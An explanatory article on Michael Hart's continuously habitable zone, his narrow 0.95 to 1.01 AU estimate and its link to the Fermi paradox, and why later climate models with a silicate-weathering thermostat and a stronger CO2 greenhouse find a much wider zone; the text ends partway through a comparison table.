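# Hart's continuously habitable zone as an answer to the Fermi paradox

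## What is the continuously habitable zone, and how could it explain the absence of aliens?

The continuously habitable zone is the range of distances from a star at which an Earth-like planet keeps liquid water on its surface continuously for billions of years. The astrophysicist Michael Hart introduced the idea in the late 1970s. In *The Evolution of the Atmosphere of the Earth*, Hart (1978) simulated 4.5 billion years of the atmosphere's history on a computer and estimated that the Sun's zone extends from roughly 0.95 to 1.01 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the mean distance from the Earth to the Sun. This band is about 9 million kilometers wide, and the Earth is close to its outer edge. A year later, Hart reported that most stars smaller than the Sun have no such zone. If those results are right, planets rarely stay mild long enough for intelligent life to evolve, which would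 help explain why no aliens have visited the Earth.

### Hart's argument from absence

Before proposing the continuously habitable zone, Hart (1975) argued in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* from an observation that most scientists had not thought of as data. Hart called it Fact A: there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. This allows for past visitors, as long as none of them settled here. Hart reasoned that if intelligent beings existed elsewhere in the Galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonized the Galaxy, much as humans spread over the Earth. Since they would then be here and are not, Hart concluded that they do not exist.

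Hart admitted that this version is too loose, because Fact A might have some other cause, and spent most of the paper trying to rule out other causes.

Interstellar travel seems feasible. At a tenth of the speed of light, a trip to Sirius takes 88 years, which a ship built to carry several generations could manage. The fuel requirement also seems manageable. A ship of mass M at that speed has a kinetic energy of about 0.005Mc², while fusing a mass F of hydrogen releases about 0.007Fc². Hart assumed that only a third of the released energy would go into motion, so each tonne of ship needs 2.14 tonnes of fuel to get up to speed. The ship also has to carry the fuel it will brake with, which brings the total fuel to about nine times the ship's own weight.

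Perhaps aliens could come to Earth but don't want to, because they prefer contemplation or are keeping it as a nature reserve. Or they might destroy themselves in nuclear wars. Hart replied that any such explanation has to hold for every civilization throughout its history, since a single exception could fill the Galaxy. This reply is much stronger if there are thousands of civilizations than if there are three or four, and Hart conceded that a few stay-at-home civilizations might exist. His argument therefore supports "very few, possibly none" better than "none".

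Hart argued that a lack of time was unlikely to explain the absence of aliens. He imagined humans settling the 100 nearest stars, with each colony then sending out its own expeditions. If the frontier moved at a tenth of the speed of light, it would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if the settlers paused between voyages for as long as each voyage took. Hart rounded this up to 2 million years. The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, which is 5,000 times as long, so a lack of time could explain the absence only if the first spacefaring species set out within the last 2 million years. If aliens visited and left, there must still be some reason why none of them stayed.

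Today this reasoning is usually called the Fermi paradox, the tension between the expectation that many civilizations should exist and the absence of any sign of them. Robert Gray (2015), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, disputed the name. He pointed out that the phrase first appeared in print in 1977, two years after Hart's paper and 27 years after the physicist Enrico Fermi asked "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos. Based on the recollections of people at the table, Gray argued that Fermi doubted the feasibility of interstellar travel and never questioned whether extraterrestrials exist. Gray would credit the argument to Hart and to the physicist Frank Tipler, who extended it in 1980 to self-replicating machines. The reasoning also assumes that colonists would fill the Galaxy quickly, include the Earth, and persist for millions or billions of years, and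 any of these assumptions could be false. Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, called Gray's case unpersuasive and ahistorical, and held that the problem, whatever its name, remains the central one for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The attribution matters little for the continuously habitable zone, since both accounts credit Hart with the strong form of the colonization argument.

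Even if sound, that argument gives grounds for thinking civilizations are rare without explaining why they should be rare in a Galaxy of around 100 billion stars. Optimists at the time reasoned that many stars have planets, that most planetary systems include an Earth-like one, that life arises on most of those, and that intelligence follows on a fair number. If Hart was right about Fact A, at least one of these steps is weak. Hart did not claim to know which, but closed the 1975 paper by suggesting that the explanation might lie in biochemistry, the dynamics of planet formation, or the formation and evolution of atmospheres. The 1978 simulations examined the last of these. A narrow zone would weaken the second step, because few planetary systems would then hold a planet that stays Earth-like. How rare that would make civilizations depends on the number of stars and planets as well as the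 width of the zone. The two arguments are independent, so if the zone turned out to be wide, Fact A would still hold and Hart would need to find a different cause.

### From the habitable zone to the continuous one

The ordinary habitable zone is the range of distances from a star at which an Earth-like planet could have liquid water on its surface at a given time. According to Gonzalez's *Habitable Zones in the Universe*, the usual calculation gives this planet the Earth's geology and original stock of water and gases, and changes only its distance or its star. William Whewell proposed a "temperate zone" around the Sun in 1853. Catling and Kasting's textbook credits the name "habitable zone" to the astronomer Su-Shu Huang, although Edward Maunder had used it in a 1913 book.

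Huang (1960), in *The Limiting Sizes of the Habitable Planets*, focused more on which stars could have habitable planets than on exact distances. The paper restated an earlier conclusion that advanced life is most likely near single main-sequence stars of classes F, G and K. Main-sequence stars fuse hydrogen in their cores; the Sun is a G star, F stars are hotter and K stars are cooler. Huang also took 3 billion years as the timescale of biological evolution. If evolution takes that long, whether a planet is in the habitable zone at one moment seems less important than whether it stays there throughout.

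In *Habitable Planets for Man* (1964), Stephen Dole of the RAND Corporation estimated the zone's limits, but only for planets where humans could live, which Dole took to require temperatures of about 0 to 30 °C. Later accounts agree that Dole put the outer edge at 1.24 AU, but some give the inner edge as 0.86 AU and others as roughly 0.7 AU.

Hart criticized such estimates for two reasons. First, they ignored the possibility that a change in temperature might amplify itself. With the ice caps and humidity held fixed, Hart calculated a present-day zone of 0.80 to 1.15 AU or wider, similar to other estimates. Second, most writers had treated the zone's edges as fixed, although the edges move over time.

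The edges of the habitable zone move outward because main-sequence stars brighten as they age. Starlight spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, so a planet at distance d from a star of luminosity L receives light in proportion to L/d². The distance at which a planet gets a given amount of light therefore grows as the square root of L. Stars brighten because fusion turns four hydrogen nuclei into one helium nucleus, which leaves fewer particles in the core to hold up the layers above. The core contracts and heats, and the star shines more strongly.

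This brightening is hard to avoid. Newman and Rood (1977), in *Implications of Solar Evolution for the Earth's Early Atmosphere*, showed from the basic equations of stellar structure that the brightness of a star like the Sun scales roughly as the 7.5th power of the average mass of its particles, so a 3% rise in that average is enough to increase its light by 25%. Solar models were in some doubt at the time because detectors were picking up fewer neutrinos from the Sun than theory predicted. So Newman and Rood examined the exotic alternatives, including a Sun with a small black hole at its center, and found a brightening of some tens of percent in nearly all of them.

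A rough calculation of how this changes the zone starts with today's range of 0.80 to 1.15 AU. It assumes that the Sun started out 25% fainter (Hart's assumption) and brightened steadily, and that the planet's atmosphere stayed the same.

| Time | Sun's brightness | Habitable zone |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion years ago | 75% | 0.69 to 1.00 AU |
| 2.25 billion years ago | 87.5% | 0.75 to 1.08 AU |
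| Today | 100% | 0.80 to 1.15 AU |
| The whole period | rising | 0.80 to 1.00 AU |

The continuously habitable zone is the overlap of all the rows above it. Today's Sun, the brightest so far, sets the inner edge, and the early Sun, the faintest, sets the outer edge. A planet at 1.1 AU is habitable now but was too cold for its first couple of billion years, while one at 0.75 AU was habitable at first but has since overheated. In this example the zone shrinks from 0.35 AU to 0.20 AU wide, before accounting for any self-reinforcing climate change. Earth, at 1 AU, is right on the outer edge.

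### The two runaways

Hart's zone is much narrower than 0.20 AU because a planet near either edge doesn't simply get a bit warmer or cooler.

A planet near the inner edge risks a runaway greenhouse effect. A warmer ocean gives off more water vapor, which absorbs infrared radiation that would otherwise escape to space. This warms the surface, which then gives off still more vapor. Beyond a certain amount of sunlight, this loop continues until the oceans have evaporated. Hart relied on the standard account of Venus, which orbits at 0.72 AU. The reactions that lock carbon dioxide into rock run quickly only where there is liquid water, so once Venus had lost its water, volcanic carbon dioxide could build up to form the thick atmosphere it has now.

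Near the outer edge, the danger is runaway glaciation. Thick ice and snow reflect 50 to 70% of sunlight, while open water reflects only a few percent, so spreading ice cools the planet and causes more ice to form. Newman and Rood drew on a simple climate model by Gerald North, in which a drop in sunlight of only a few percent freezes the Earth completely, but thawing it takes about 1.3 times today's sunlight. This asymmetry is why continuity matters so much. By North's figures, a planet at the Earth's distance that froze over when the Sun was young would still be frozen now.

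Even then, studies disagreed about how much sunlight the Earth could lose before ice covered it. Two of the studies Hart cited put the threshold at a 1.6% cut, the same as moving the Earth 0.8% farther out. In a third, by Wetherald and Manabe, the Earth didn't freeze over even after a 4% cut. Hart thought the third result was probably closer to the truth, since the Earth had evidently not frozen, but he still placed the outer limit only about 1% beyond the Earth's orbit. In his simulation, the risk of freezing was greatest about 2 billion years ago, when the Sun was fainter than it is today and the atmosphere had just lost some of its warming gases.

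### The faint young Sun

The table above puts the Earth on its outer edge, and calculations of the Earth's past temperature show a more serious form of the same difficulty. In *Earth and Mars*, Sagan and Mullen (1972) calculated that temperature from the balance between the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it radiates, assuming that the Sun was fainter in the past and that its brightness has changed by 30% over the Earth's lifetime. With today's atmosphere and reflectivity, the average temperature would have been below the freezing point of seawater until about 2.3 billion years ago, and around −10 °C four billion years ago.

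Geological evidence contradicts this. Pillow lavas (which form when lava erupts under water), mud cracks and ripple marks in southern Africa point to abundant liquid water 3.2 billion years ago, and there are microfossils of about the same age. The early Earth was wet even though the Sun was some 25 to 30% fainter than it is now, a puzzle known as the faint young Sun problem.

Sagan and Mullen considered three possible sources of the error. Revising the Sun's history did not help, because their best estimate of its brightening was 40%, which made the discrepancy larger. A darker Earth would have absorbed more sunlight, but a cold planet has more ice and should reflect more. They turned last to the atmosphere. They set carbon dioxide aside on the grounds that its strongest absorption bands are already nearly saturated, a judgment that later modelers reversed, and proposed ammonia instead.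 Ten parts per million would block infrared wavelengths that now escape freely to space, and keep the oceans well above freezing. Ammonia doesn't last in air that contains oxygen, so this extra warmth would have faded once photosynthesis began adding oxygen to the atmosphere. Sunlight also breaks ammonia down, so Sagan and Mullen had to assume that some process kept replacing it.

Hart's simulation has a similar history, with a strong early greenhouse effect that collapses when free oxygen appears. Newman and Rood, who had seen the work before publication, also mentioned Hart's finding that the simulated Earth needed a brightening Sun to stay habitable.

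They saw two possible explanations. The atmosphere may have changed by luck at about the right pace to offset the brightening Sun, or something may have acted as a thermostat. The candidate they mentioned was life, which could have adjusted the air to keep the temperature steady. The difference matters a lot for the Fermi paradox because it affects how wide the habitable zone is. If it was luck, a planet slightly nearer the Sun or farther from it would probably not have stayed habitable, which fits Hart's narrow zone. With a thermostat, a planet could stay habitable across a much wider range of distances. *Habitable zones around main sequence stars* (Kasting, Whitmire and Reynolds, 1993) included a thermostat based on rock and carbon dioxide, and put the zone that stays habitable for 4.6 billion years at 0.95 to 1.15 AU, more than three times as wide as Hart's.

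## How did Hart's model produce such a narrow zone?

Hart's zone is narrow because the Earth in his simulation barely stayed habitable. It was hot at first and would have overheated if it had been 5% nearer the Sun. About 2 billion years ago, the simulated Earth lost most of its greenhouse gases and cooled to within about a degree of freezing over permanently. A planet 1% farther out did freeze. Both edges of the zone depend on how the program calculated temperature from sunlight and gases, and that calculation underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide.

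### One step of the program

Hart started with an airless Earth 4.5 billion years ago and simulated its development in 1,800 steps of 2.5 million years each. Steps a tenth as long gave almost the same results. In each step, the program calculated the chemistry first and the temperature last.

Hart assumed that volcanoes released gas from the planet's interior at a rate that fell exponentially, by 63% every 800 million years, and that the mix of gases never changed. In the run that best matched the real Earth, the mix was equivalent by weight to 84.4% water, 14.3% carbon dioxide, 1.1% methane and 0.2% nitrogen. Most of the water condensed into oceans, and the vapor left in the air increased by about 7% per degree of warming.

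The program then removed carbon dioxide. When the gas dissolves in water it reacts with silicate rock and ends up as limestone, a process Hart called the Urey reaction. He made the rate proportional to the excess of dissolved carbon dioxide over an equilibrium amount:

removal rate = U × (dissolved CO₂ − equilibrium CO₂)

With Hart's value of U, 6 × 10⁻⁹ per year, each step removed about 1.5% of the excess. The amount of carbon dioxide in the air fell by a factor of nearly a thousand over the best-fitting run, although some later accounts say that Hart held it fixed. He did not include any effect of temperature on U. Gonzalez lists this omission among the main criticisms of the model, because on a real planet weathering slows in the cold and lets carbon dioxide build up.

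In Hart's model, oxygen came from two sources. Sunlight splits water vapor high in the atmosphere, and when the hydrogen escapes to space, the oxygen stays behind. Photosynthesis also releases oxygen, but rotting uses it up, so there is a net gain only from organic matter that sediment buries before it can rot. Hart assumed that life began after 800 million years of liquid water below 42 °C and stayed in the sea until the air held enough oxygen and ozone to screen out ultraviolet light. The oxygen reacted with methane, ammonia and minerals in surface rocks, and only the remainder stayed in the air.

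The program then calculated the albedo, the fraction of sunlight the planet reflects, by averaging the reflectivity of clouds (52%), ice (70%), rock, plants and open water according to the area each covered. Clouds contribute about 0.245 of today's total of 0.30. Hart made cloud cover proportional to the amount of water vapor in the air.

The albedo and the Sun's brightness give the effective temperature Tₑ, which is how warm the planet would be with no greenhouse effect. Hart then calculated the surface temperature Tₛ as

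Tₛ = Tₑ + 0.43 Tₑ [(1 + 0.75τ)^(1/4) − 1]

Here τ is the optical depth, a measure of how strongly the atmosphere blocks outgoing infrared radiation. The formula treats air as "grey", meaning equally opaque at every infrared wavelength, which real air isn't. The factor of 0.43 allows for convection, which carries heat away from the surface. Hart chose its value solely to reproduce the present greenhouse effect.

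For today's Earth, Tₑ is 255 kelvin (K), or −18 °C. Water vapor contributes 2.34 to τ and carbon dioxide 0.15, for a total of 2.49. Then 1 + 0.75τ is 2.87, and its fourth root is 1.301. The greenhouse effect is 0.43 × 255 × 0.301, or 33 K, which gives a surface temperature of 288 K (15 °C). Without the convection factor of 0.43, the surface temperature would be 332 K (59 °C).

Temperature affects vapor, clouds and ice, and they affect temperature. The program therefore repeated these calculations until the numbers agreed, then moved on to the next 2.5 million years.

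### A margin of one degree

In the best-fitting run, the early Earth was hot even though the Sun was faint. Earth's average surface temperature peaked at 317 K (44 °C) about 3.75 billion years ago because of carbon dioxide, methane, water vapor and a trace of ammonia. Clouds covered the whole planet and reflected about half of the sunlight.

These clouds limited the warming, since a warmer planet had more of them and absorbed less light. But by Hart's figures, cloud cover reaches 100% when the planet is about 11 degrees warmer than today, and further warming adds vapor without adding shade. In his model, the young Earth spent well over a billion years above that temperature. When Hart moved it closer to the Sun than 0.95 AU and left everything else the same, it went into a runaway greenhouse early in its history. The same happened in a few runs where he made the interior release its gas much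 faster.

Meanwhile, oxygen was destroying the methane and ammonia, and by about 2 billion years ago only traces were left. The temperature dropped from 294 K to 281 K in 250 million years, then reached a low of 279 K between 1.75 and 1.5 billion years ago. Thinning clouds slowed the fall by letting in more sunlight, but this effect also has a limit. Once a planet has few clouds and large ice caps, further cooling makes it more reflective. In Hart's runs, this began at an average temperature of about 278 K (5 °C), so a planet could be doomed to freeze while its average temperature was still above freezing.

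The Earth therefore avoided freezing over by about one degree, and this margin sets the zone's outer edge. A planet at 1.01 AU gets 2% less sunlight. Since temperature varies as the fourth root of absorbed sunlight, this cools the surface by about 0.5%, or 1.4 K, before any feedbacks, which is enough to take a surface at 279 K below the threshold. In Hart's run at 1.01 AU, the planet's early history was similar to the Earth's, but it froze over about 2 billion years ago.

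Many other runs froze too. Hart often continued them for another 2 billion years or more, with volcanic carbon dioxide accumulating in the air, but none of the planets thawed. An ice-covered Earth reflecting 70% of today's sunlight would have an effective temperature of about 206 K. Hart's formula suggests that τ would have to reach about 11, more than four times its present value, to warm the surface to 273 K and start melting the ice. Nearly all of that would have to come from carbon dioxide, because such cold air holds very little water vapor.

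### Why small stars had no zone

In *Habitable Zones about Main Sequence Stars* (1979), Hart extended the simulations to other stars and revised the Sun's zone to 0.958 to 1.004 AU, which is about 7 million kilometers wide. He also found a rule for how the width depends on the star:

r_outer / r_inner ∝ [L(3.5) / L(1.0)]^(1/2)

where L(t) is the star's luminosity after t billion years.

The rule follows from when the planet risks overheating and when it risks freezing. Overheating is a risk early, at about 1 billion years, when the greenhouse effect is strong. The inner edge is the distance at which the planet then receives just less than the critical amount of light, so it is proportional to the square root of L(1.0). Freezing is a risk later, at about 3.5 billion years, after the methane and ammonia have gone, so the outer edge is proportional to the square root of L(3.5). Dividing one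 edge by the other gives the rule.

In Hart's model, the planet loses its greenhouse gases as its star grows brighter, and the two changes partly cancel. This is why the simulated Earth needed a brightening Sun. It is also why a star that brightens more between the two dates has a wider zone. If the atmosphere never changed, brightening could only shrink the zone.

Hart assumed in 1978 that the Sun brightened steadily from 75% of its present luminosity, which would put it at 81% after 1 billion years and 94% after 3.5 billion. Together with the 1979 limits, this implies that a planet overheats at 1 billion years if it gets more than about 88% of the sunlight the Earth gets today, and freezes at 3.5 billion years if it gets less than about 94%. No constant level of sunlight is safe at both ages, so a zone can exist only if the star brightens by at least about 7% between them.

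Small stars use up their hydrogen slowly, so they brighten slowly. Hart concluded that stars below about 0.83 solar masses have no continuously habitable zone, which rules out most K stars and all M stars, the most common kind. This conclusion is even less robust than his estimate of the width of the Sun's zone. If the coldest period had been about 5 degrees warmer, the gap between 88% and 94% would have closed, and even a star that never brightened would have had a zone.

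### Adjustable constants

It is unclear whether the model's figures were accurate to within a few degrees, because Hart could not calculate many of its constants directly. These included the removal rate for carbon dioxide, the burial rate for organic matter and the exact mix of volcanic gases. He adjusted them until a run ended with today's atmosphere, temperature and sedimentary rocks, had oxygen appear about 2 billion years ago, and avoided both a runaway greenhouse and runaway glaciation.

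The best run met these conditions well. For example, it locked up 2.5 × 10²³ grams of carbon dioxide in limestone and similar rocks, within the published estimates of 1.6 to 2.6 × 10²³ grams. A match that comes from adjusting the constants shows that known processes could have produced the present Earth, but it is weak evidence that the simulated history is right.

Hart described the run as one example of a possible history. He wrote that he had not tried every combination of constants and that another might give a wider zone. But he expected all acceptable histories to look similar in several key respects, since in each one Earth would have to gain oxygen at about the same time and avoid the same runaways as the Sun brightened.

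Because the margin is only one degree, sets of constants that produce similar temperature histories can produce zones of different widths. Suppose another set gave the same history except for a minimum of 282 K instead of 279 K. The two temperature curves would be hard to tell apart on a graph covering 4.5 billion years, but the outer edge would move from about 1.01 to about 1.03 AU before feedbacks, making the 1978 zone about a third wider.

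The climate scientists Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson objected in 1980 that climate science was too uncertain to support estimates like Hart's. In a 1983 letter to Barton Levenson, who had written a rejected reply to Hart's paper as a high-school student, Schneider called Hart's conclusions "completely unjustified", according to Levenson's article *Why Hart Found Narrow Ecospheres*, published by the blogger Eli Rabett (2015). Schneider and Thompson's objection is a reason to distrust the narrow zone, but it doesn't show whether the true zone is wider or narrower.

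### The weak greenhouse

Owen, Cess and Ramanathan (1979) gave a better clue to the direction of the error in *Enhanced CO2 greenhouse to compensate for reduced solar luminosity on early Earth*. They put the carbon dioxide history from Hart's 1978 simulation into a model that treated the gas's absorption bands separately. They left out methane and ammonia, which they thought could not have lasted in the early atmosphere.

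| Billion years ago | Carbon dioxide (today = 1) | Surface temperature, Hart | Surface temperature, Owen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 | 970 | 305 K | 310 K |
| 3.5 | 220 | 315 K | 296 K |
| 3.0 | 100 | 304 K | 293 K |
| 2.5 | 57 | 297 K | 292 K |
| 2.0 | 27 | 281 K | 290 K |
| 1.5 | 9 | 279 K | 288 K |
| 1.0 | 2 | 280 K | 286 K |
| 0.5 | 1 | 283 K | 287 K |
| Today | 1 | 288 K | 290 K |

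In the new calculation, the sudden cooling 2 billion years ago disappears, and the Earth is never more than 4 degrees colder than today, compared with 9 degrees in Hart's. That 5-degree difference is about what would have given small stars a zone. Some of the extra warmth came from weak absorption bands that earlier studies had ignored and that matter only when there is a lot of carbon dioxide. Without them, the temperature 2 billion years ago comes out at 286 K instead of 290 K.

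Owen and colleagues left out the feedback from spreading ice. They argued that this omission would, if anything, make their temperatures too low, because most of them were above today's. That doesn't hold for the last 1.5 billion years in the table, when the Earth was slightly colder than now and ice would have cooled it further. Still, the lowest temperature is 8 degrees above Hart's freezing threshold.

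They also estimated that if the Earth had frozen at the very beginning, the carbon dioxide of 4.25 billion years ago, about 0.3 bar, would have warmed it to 285 K and thawed it, even under the faint young Sun. In Hart's runs, by contrast, frozen planets stayed frozen for billions of years.

Hart's model also treated clouds incorrectly. In it, a warmer planet has more clouds, which cool it by reflecting sunlight, but Hart ignored the infrared radiation that clouds trap. Owen and colleagues pointed out that this gives a strong stabilizing effect, which the cloud studies of the time did not support. But a stabilizing effect should keep a planet habitable over a wider range of distances, so this error alone would probably have made Hart's zone too wide and can't explain why it was narrow.

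Levenson (2015) concluded that the zone was so narrow because Hart had unknowingly made carbon dioxide too weak a greenhouse gas. Hart attributed only 0.15 of the 2.49 units of optical depth in today's atmosphere, or 6%, to carbon dioxide. More detailed models put its share of the clear-sky greenhouse effect at 9 to 26%. Under Hart's formula, removing all the carbon dioxide would cool the Earth by only 1.4 degrees before water vapor and ice responded.

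This matters most on a cold planet, because water vapor condenses as the air cools. A planet that relies on vapor for 94% of its greenhouse effect therefore loses that warming as temperatures fall. Carbon dioxide stays in the air at those temperatures.

Levenson traces the mistake to laboratory data. Hart cited a 1960 study by Walter Elsasser and Margaret Culbertson, based on measurements of carbon dioxide in glass tubes. In the band that matters most for planets like the Earth, around 15 micrometers, their absorption figures average 0.44 square meters per kilogram. Later estimates are 16 to 20, roughly 40 times as high. A 1963 study led by Rudolf Hanel, whom Hart thanked for advice, gave an even lower figure, 0.07. The data's exact effect on the model is less certain than its source, because Hart's formula converts absorption into warming only indirectly. James Kasting, whose model later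 gave a wider zone, wrote in 2010 that it was unclear exactly why Hart's planets never recovered from freezing.

Limited computing power probably contributed. Models that calculated radiation and convection in more detail had existed since 1964, but running one at each of 1,800 steps would have taken far too much computer time. Hart also thought the extra detail would be wasted because the rest of the program was so rough. The comparison with Owen and colleagues suggests it would have mattered, because better radiation physics removed the near-freeze without any change to the carbon dioxide history.

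### Why the result looked normal

Levenson argued that Hart had no reason to suspect the radiation model because its results agreed with earlier work. Earlier studies had put the Earth between two nearby dangers, but nobody had combined them into a single zone.

Rasool and De Bergh (1970) calculated in *The runaway greenhouse and the accumulation of CO2 in the Venus atmosphere* that the Earth might have become hot and sterile if it had formed only 6 to 10 million kilometers nearer the Sun, at 0.93 to 0.96 AU. Hart's inner edge of 0.95 AU is within that range.

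The main precedent for the outer edge was Budyko's 1969 paper, *The effect of solar radiation variations on the climate of the Earth*. Budyko divided the Earth into bands of latitude and balanced the sunlight each absorbed against the heat it radiated and exchanged with the rest of the planet. A 1% drop in sunlight cooled the Earth by 1.5 degrees with the ice fixed. If the ice could spread, the same drop cooled it by 5 degrees, and a 1.5% drop cooled it by 9. At 1.6%, the ice reached about 50° latitude, roughly that of the English Channel, and then kept advancing to the equator with no further dimming. That threshold corresponds to an orbit at 1.008 AU. William Sellers's similar model, published the same year, put the limit at 1.01 to 1.025 AU, by Levenson's reckoning.

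Hart cited both Budyko and Rasool and De Bergh as support. His model and Budyko's put the outer edge at nearly the same distance, but this was weaker support than it seemed because the two models froze the Earth under different conditions. Budyko had dimmed the Sun under today's atmosphere, whereas Hart's planet froze in the distant past after losing its methane and ammonia. The models also disagreed about how easily the Earth freezes. Hart's Earth stayed unfrozen a billion years ago with 5.6% less sunlight than today and only twice the carbon dioxide, which was far more dimming than Budyko's Earth could tolerate.

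## Why do later models find a wider zone, and how wide is it now?

Later models find a wider zone mainly because they include a climate feedback that Hart left out. On a cold planet, rock weathering slows, volcanic carbon dioxide builds up in the air, and the planet warms. For a zone that lasts 4.6 billion years around the Sun, this feedback moves the outer edge from about 1.01 AU to between 1.15 and 1.42 AU, depending on the model. The inner edge has stayed within a few percent of Hart's 0.95 AU. All of the wider figures assume that the feedback works on other planets, which nobody has confirmed.

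### A thermostat made of rock

Newman and Rood had not settled whether luck or a stabilizing feedback kept the Earth mild as the Sun brightened. *A Negative Feedback Mechanism for the Long-Term Stabilization of Earth's Surface Temperature* (Walker, Hays and Kasting, 1981) proposed that silicate weathering provides such a feedback.

Volcanoes and the heating of buried rock release about 330 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That is enough to double the carbon in the air and oceans in 400,000 years, so over geological time something must remove the gas as fast as it arrives. Weathering does this, through the reaction that turns carbon dioxide and silicate rock into limestone. Rain supplies the water, and rivers carry the dissolved products to the sea. Kasting and Catling (2003), in *Evolution of a Habitable Planet*, wrote the overall reaction with the simplest calcium silicate standing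 in for all silicate rock:

CO₂ + CaSiO₃ → CaCO₃ + SiO₂

Plate tectonics later drags some of the limestone deep underground, where heat reverses the reaction, and volcanoes return the gas to the air.

The cycle acts as a thermostat because weathering is faster in warm, wet climates. Rivers in wet tropical regions carry away about 4.2 tonnes of dissolved silica per square kilometer each year, compared with 1.6 tonnes in wet subarctic forest. If a planet cools, weathering removes less carbon dioxide than volcanoes supply, so the gas accumulates and warms the planet until the two rates match again. If the planet warms, weathering speeds up and carbon dioxide declines.

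Walker and colleagues estimated the weathering rate W as

W / W₀ = (P / P₀)^0.3 × exp(ΔT / 13.7)

where P is the pressure of carbon dioxide, ΔT is the change in average surface temperature in degrees, and the zeros mark today's values. If the Earth were 10 degrees colder with the same carbon dioxide, weathering would run at 48% of today's rate. For weathering to keep up with today's volcanoes at that temperature, the air would need about 11 times as much carbon dioxide as now.

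In their model, this thermostat only halves the cooling caused by a Sun 25% fainter than today's, from about 36 degrees with constant carbon dioxide to 18 degrees. The Earth's average temperature would still be −8 °C, so they suggested that the early Earth also had more active volcanoes or less land to weather. They were confident about the mechanism but called its quantitative details speculative. The exponent of 0.3, for example, came from laboratory experiments on feldspar at 100 to 200 °C.

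The feedback is strongest on a frozen planet. Without rain or running water, weathering nearly stops, while volcanoes keep erupting through the ice. At today's rate they would add 1 bar of carbon dioxide (roughly the pressure of the Earth's atmosphere) in 20 million years. Kasting and Catling estimate that melting a completely frozen Earth would take about 0.3 bar, which would build up in some 10 million years. North's finding that a frozen Earth needs 1.3 times today's sunlight to thaw therefore applies only if the atmosphere stays the same.

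Carbon dioxide built up on the frozen planets in Hart's model too, but they never thawed. The thaw in later models therefore also depends on the stronger greenhouse effect that Owen and colleagues calculated.

### What sets the two edges

Kasting (1988), in *Runaway and Moist Greenhouse Atmospheres and the Evolution of Earth and Venus*, calculated how much extra sunlight the Earth could stand. He used a one-dimensional model, which represents the whole atmosphere as a single column of air. He fixed the surface temperature and worked out how much sunlight would sustain it:

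S = (infrared emitted) / (sunlight absorbed at the Earth's distance)

A planet that needs S times the Earth's sunlight belongs at 1/√S AU.

In the model, infrared emission rose as the surface warmed, then leveled off at about 310 watts per square meter because the air held so much water vapor that only its top layers could radiate to space. A planet that absorbs more than this keeps warming until its oceans evaporate completely. This runaway greenhouse began at 1.4 times the sunlight Earth receives today, equivalent to a distance of about 0.85 AU from the Sun.

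But the planet would lose its water well before that. Today the cold upper air holds only a few molecules of water per million. At about 1.1 times today's sunlight, much more vapor gets that high, where sunlight splits it and the hydrogen escapes to space. Once vapor there exceeds about one part in a thousand, the Earth could lose its oceans in less than 4 billion years. This state is called a moist greenhouse, and it puts the inner edge at 0.95 AU. Kasting noted that Hart had reached the same figure for different reasons. In Hart's model the planet overheats early under a thick atmosphere, while in Kasting's it dries out later as the Sun brightens.

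The thermostat moves the outer edge much farther from the Sun. *High-CO2 Climates and Observables in the Outer Habitable Zone* (2026) puts today's outer limit at 1.01 AU for a planet with exactly the Earth's air, and at 1.67 AU if carbon dioxide can build up.

Carbon dioxide can't keep a planet warm at every distance, though, because it scatters sunlight back to space as well as trapping heat, and it condenses in very cold air. In *Habitable zones around main sequence stars*, Kasting, Whitmire and Reynolds set a cautious outer limit of 1.37 AU, where carbon dioxide clouds first form, because they expected the clouds to cool the planet. They put today's zone at 0.95 to 1.37 AU.

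The young Sun, at about 70% of its present brightness, sets the outer edge of their continuously habitable zone:

1.37 × √0.7 = 1.15 AU

With today's inner edge, the zone runs from 0.95 to 1.15 AU.

Later papers usually quote the 1993 study's outer limit as 1.67 AU instead, the maximum greenhouse limit, beyond which extra carbon dioxide reflects more heat than it traps. Kopparapu, Ramirez, Kasting and colleagues (2013), in *Habitable Zones Around Main-Sequence Stars: New Estimates*, advised disregarding the 1.37 AU limit because later work had found that carbon dioxide clouds generally warm a planet by scattering infrared back toward the surface. The warming depends heavily on cloud cover. In one calculation, thick clouds added as much as 70 degrees when they covered the whole sky, but only about 40 when they covered three quarters of it.

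The choice between these limits affects the zone's width more than any later revision does. Multiplying 1.67 AU by √0.7 gives an outer edge of 1.40 AU, which makes the continuous zone more than twice as wide as the figure published in 1993.

### The current figures

Kopparapu and colleagues used newer data on how gases absorb light and moved today's zone to 0.99 to 1.70 AU. Water vapor absorbs more sunlight than the 1993 model had assumed, so planets near the inner edge warm more easily. The Earth is now only 1% from the inner edge, where it would lose its oceans, whereas Hart's model put it 1% from freezing at the outer edge.

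That inner edge is probably too far from the Sun. A one-dimensional model of this kind assumes that air is saturated with water everywhere and that clouds do not respond to warming. Leconte and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth-like planets*, used a three-dimensional model with winds and clouds. Sinking air kept parts of the subtropics dry, and heat escaped to space through these dry regions. The runaway greenhouse began at about 1.1 times today's sunlight, or 0.95 AU. Until then, the upper atmosphere stayed too dry for rapid water loss.

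Until recently, the standard one-dimensional figures all came from successive versions of the same model. Haqq-Misra, Wolf and Kopparapu (2026), in *Validation of Habitable Zone Limits with a New Radiative–Convective Equilibrium Climate Model*, built a new model with separately developed code. They put the moist greenhouse limit at 0.970 AU, the runaway limit at 0.966 AU and the outer edge at 1.611 AU, where a planet needs 8.7 bars of carbon dioxide. Most of the difference from the 2013 results came from the absorption data.

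This agreement makes a large radiation error like Hart's unlikely. It doesn't test the thermostat, which both models assume. For the outer edge, each model calculates how much sunlight a planet needs to stay at 273 K under various amounts of carbon dioxide, but not whether volcanoes could maintain those amounts.

The last column below gives a continuous zone for each estimate. Only those in the first two rows are published. The others are illustrations, calculated by multiplying today's outer edge by √0.7 and leaving the inner edge unchanged.

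| Model | Today's zone (AU) | Zone lasting about 4.6 billion years (AU) |
|---|---|---|
| Hart, 1978 | – | 0.95 to 1.01 |
| Kasting, Whitmire and Reynolds, 1993, cloud limit | 0.95 to 1.37 | 0.95 to 1.15 |
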